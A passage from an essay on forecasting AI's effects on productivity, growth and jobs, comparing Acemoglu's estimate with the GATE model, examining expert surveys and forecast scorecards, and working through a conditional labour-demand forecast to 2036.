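This is the gain in productivity over the whole decade, and the gain in GDP is a little larger because companies also invest more. Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with a very different one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached this way. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a gain of 20 percent, about 28 times Acemoglu's. It replaces the 27 percent saving with a productivity boost of 175 percent,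 which it projects from experiments with successive AI models, making the result about 6.5 times larger. It also assumes that companies automate every exposed task within the decade, instead of 23 percent of them, which multiplies the result by another 4.3.

The 20 percent is too high even on those assumptions, because it is based on a cost saving of 175 percent, and a saving can't exceed 100 percent. A person who becomes 175 percent more productive at a task needs 64 percent less time for it. Using 64 percent in the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent, which is close to Goldman Sachs's figure and still ten times Acemoglu's.

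In GATE, by contrast, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks and run more "digital workers", and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. When they added cautious investors, developers who capture only some of AI's benefits, and workers who could not change tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They don't believe the model's near-term figures, and call its default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

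| | Acemoglu's estimate | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI does | About 5% within ten years | More as computing power grows, and eventually all |
| How AI raises output | It makes existing work cheaper | It also adds digital workers without a fixed limit |
| Delay before companies use it | Counts only tasks worth automating within ten years | None built in |
| Physical work | Mostly outside the estimate | AI can do it without needing robots |
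| New tasks for people | Outside the main estimate | None |

The second row explains most of the gap in growth. If AI cuts the cost of a twentieth of all work by a quarter, the gain can't be large, however the economy uses the savings. That limit doesn't apply if each new data centre is equivalent to adding workers. Critics have objected to both models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important ways AI could affect it. A reader's comment on *On not feeling the AGI* points out that GATE in effect has only one consumer product. Products that AI fails to make cheaper therefore can't slow growth in the model.

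GATE also assumes by default that displaced workers move at once, and without loss, to tasks that AI can't yet do, which is an idealized version of the old pattern. We can use its formula and default settings to calculate how much this adds. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks. The total amount of work the economy gets done then rises by about 147 percent if all the displaced workers move to the other 70 percent, but by only 73 percent if none of them can. People who accept GATE's growth forecast but expect displaced workers to be stranded should therefore expect somewhat less growth.

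Neither model covers pay in much detail. *GATE* does not calculate wages. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, but will probably increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across groups of workers. An analysis by the research organisation RAND addresses more directly whether agents are different, though it forecasts output rather than wages. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them completely. It finds that output grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in the Agent World, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation. RAND treats these estimates as upper bounds because it assumes that the agents are safe and that companies succeed in using them.

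Acemoglu has changed his mind about some of the inputs to his forecast. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but maintained that companies were still slow to adopt them. In a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese, he still expected AI to be able to fully replace people in less than 5 percent of work over ten years. That forecast is reasonable if slow adoption is what holds AI back, but poor if the main limit was the ability of the models he was looking at in 2024.

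### What a survey question asks

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The median date for a 50 percent chance of this was 2047. It asked others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median date was 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. The researchers who answered about occupations also had to name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to think of harder cases. A 25-year-old who relied on the task forecast would expect machines to match her at everything by the time she was 49,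 but if she relied on the occupation forecast, she would not expect it in her lifetime.

The median dates had also moved by 13 and 48 years in twelve months, from 2060 and 2164 in the previous year's survey. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, 21 months after that survey.

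Both wordings are about whether somebody could build the machines, not about jobs. Even if a machine could do a job more cheaply, it could still take years to find customers, get a licence or build a factory. Newer expert panels forecast things that researchers can check sooner. Members of the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, forecast the share of work tasks that people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most expected 4 percent, and the real figure was 5.7 percent. But researchers can't tell from this share, or from exposure scores, whether workers gain or lose. It would be better to ask what share of the people who lose jobs in highly exposed occupations in 2028 will earn at least 90 percent of their old pay two years later.

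### Why forecasters can be too cautious about AI and too bold about jobs

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026.

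Other scorecards show different results because they include different forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath and it scored 40.7 percent, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, collects the boldest public predictions. By August, it had judged five of them and found that only one had come true.

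That one was about ability, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are far too few to prove anything, and the site picks loud ones, which are likelier to be wrong. But there is a good reason to expect such a difference. The effect on jobs depends on ability, on how much of that ability companies use, and on how much other work appears:

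net work lost = tasks AI can do × share handed over × share not replaced by other work

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do 20 percent of tasks, companies to hand over half of those, and other work to replace 40 percent of what people lose. The forecast is a net loss of 6 percent. If AI turns out to be able to do 40 percent of tasks, but companies hand over only a tenth of those and other work replaces three-quarters of the loss, the actual net loss is 1 percent. The forecaster expected AI to be able to do half as many tasks as it could, yet predicted six times the actual loss, and either error could easily have gone the other way.

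Correctly predicting what AI can do is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about wages. Todd underestimated the technology but correctly predicted, as most forecasters did, that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP. The effect on jobs could still grow quickly without any better AI if companies are using only a small part of what it can already do.

In his best-known forecast, Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The closest measure is employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 3 percent a year. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it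 would have to fall by about 14 percent a year from June 2026. That would be a sharp acceleration, though AI's scores on freelance projects have recently accelerated by more.

Forecasters can make their claims easier to judge by saying in advance what results would count against them. Gupta and Kumar found that their exposure scores did not predict which occupations shrank between 2023 and 2024, with a correlation of −0.04. They predicted that the correlation would be stronger than −0.15 in the following year's data and promised to report the result whatever it was.

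### A conditional forecast

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some condition holds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are useful when people dispute whether a pattern will hold, because those who disagree about the condition can still agree about what follows from it.

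The example below runs from 2026 to 2036 and starts with 100 units of work that people do today. Breadth is the share of that work that AI could do by 2036 to an employer's standard and more cheaply than a person. Adoption is the share of the work AI could do that employers have handed over to it by then. New tasks equal to 0.5 units appear every year, and people do each one until its automation lag ends. Demand also grows for the work that people still do.

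labour demand = (100 − 100 × breadth × adoption + new tasks people still do) × (1 + growth in demand)

These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The two cases differ only in breadth and automation lag, where the disagreement about generalist agents lies.

| | If the pattern holds | If the pattern ends |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 25% | 60% |
| Automation lag | At least 10 years | 3 years |
| Adoption | 40% | 40% |
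| Growth in demand for human work | 8% | 8% |
| Work that people lose | 10 | 24 |
| New tasks people still do in 2036 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Labour demand in 2036 | 103 | 84 |

There is slightly more work for people in 2036 than today if the pattern holds, and 16 percent less if it ends. That loss could mean 16 percent fewer jobs at today's pay. It could also mean that everybody finds work but at lower pay. Pay would fall by about 16 percent if employers would hire proportionally more people as wages fall. Berger's prediction of falling wages without mass unemployment would be closer to this second outcome.

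Greater breadth causes most of the fall in labour demand in the first decade. Raising breadth to 60 percent while keeping the long lag gives a labour demand of 87, while shortening the lag and keeping breadth at 25 percent gives 99. The lag matters more over time, because with a three-year lag people never have more than 1.5 units of new tasks.

Assuming the same growth in demand in both cases may be unfair, because more automation saves more money. If AI does the work at half the human cost, customers save the equivalent of 5 units in the first case and 12 in the second, and they would spend some of that on human work. But even if demand grew by 15 percent in the second case, labour demand would only reach 89. Demand would have to grow by 29 percent for labour demand to return to 100.

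It is more useful to keep the two cases separate, and watch for signs of which one is happening, than to average them. With Laplace's one-in-six chance that the pattern ends, the average labour demand is about 99, which misleadingly looks like a forecast that almost nothing will happen. A government that planned for 99 would be unprepared for the one case in which it had a lot to do.

| Input | Signs that it should be higher | Signs that it should be lower |
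|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One new model meets employers' standards in several neighbouring fields at once, or robots reliably finish unfamiliar tasks in real workplaces | New models improve mainly where they were already strong |
| Automation lag | Jobs that AI created, such as reviewing its work, keep growing for years without losing pay | Each reviewer oversees more agents every year, and new job titles soon vanish from advertisements |
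| Adoption | Companies stop checking every piece of an agent's work and give agents whole projects | Companies end trials without handing over any work |
| Demand for human work | Openings and pay both rise in jobs with little exposure to AI | Openings there stay flat, or pay falls as displaced workers arrive |

Adoption is probably the easiest of these to observe and to misread. If it rises from 40 to 60 percent, labour demand falls from 103 to 97 in the first case and from 84 to 71 in the second. Fewer people would work in exposed jobs in both cases, so that decline alone should not change anyone's views on breadth or the automation lag. Pay in less exposed work is a better test, but it will take longer to show a trend.

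Signs of breadth could arrive much sooner. The Remote Labor Index has too few projects in each field to show how evenly agents are improving, but suppose a larger version showed in 2027 that one model could do 80 percent of the projects in every field. A forecaster might then raise breadth from 25 percent to 40. The result would not justify going to 60, because freelance projects are only a small part of all work. With nothing else changed, the move to 40 would turn a forecast of 3 percent more work for people in 2036 into one of 4 percent less.
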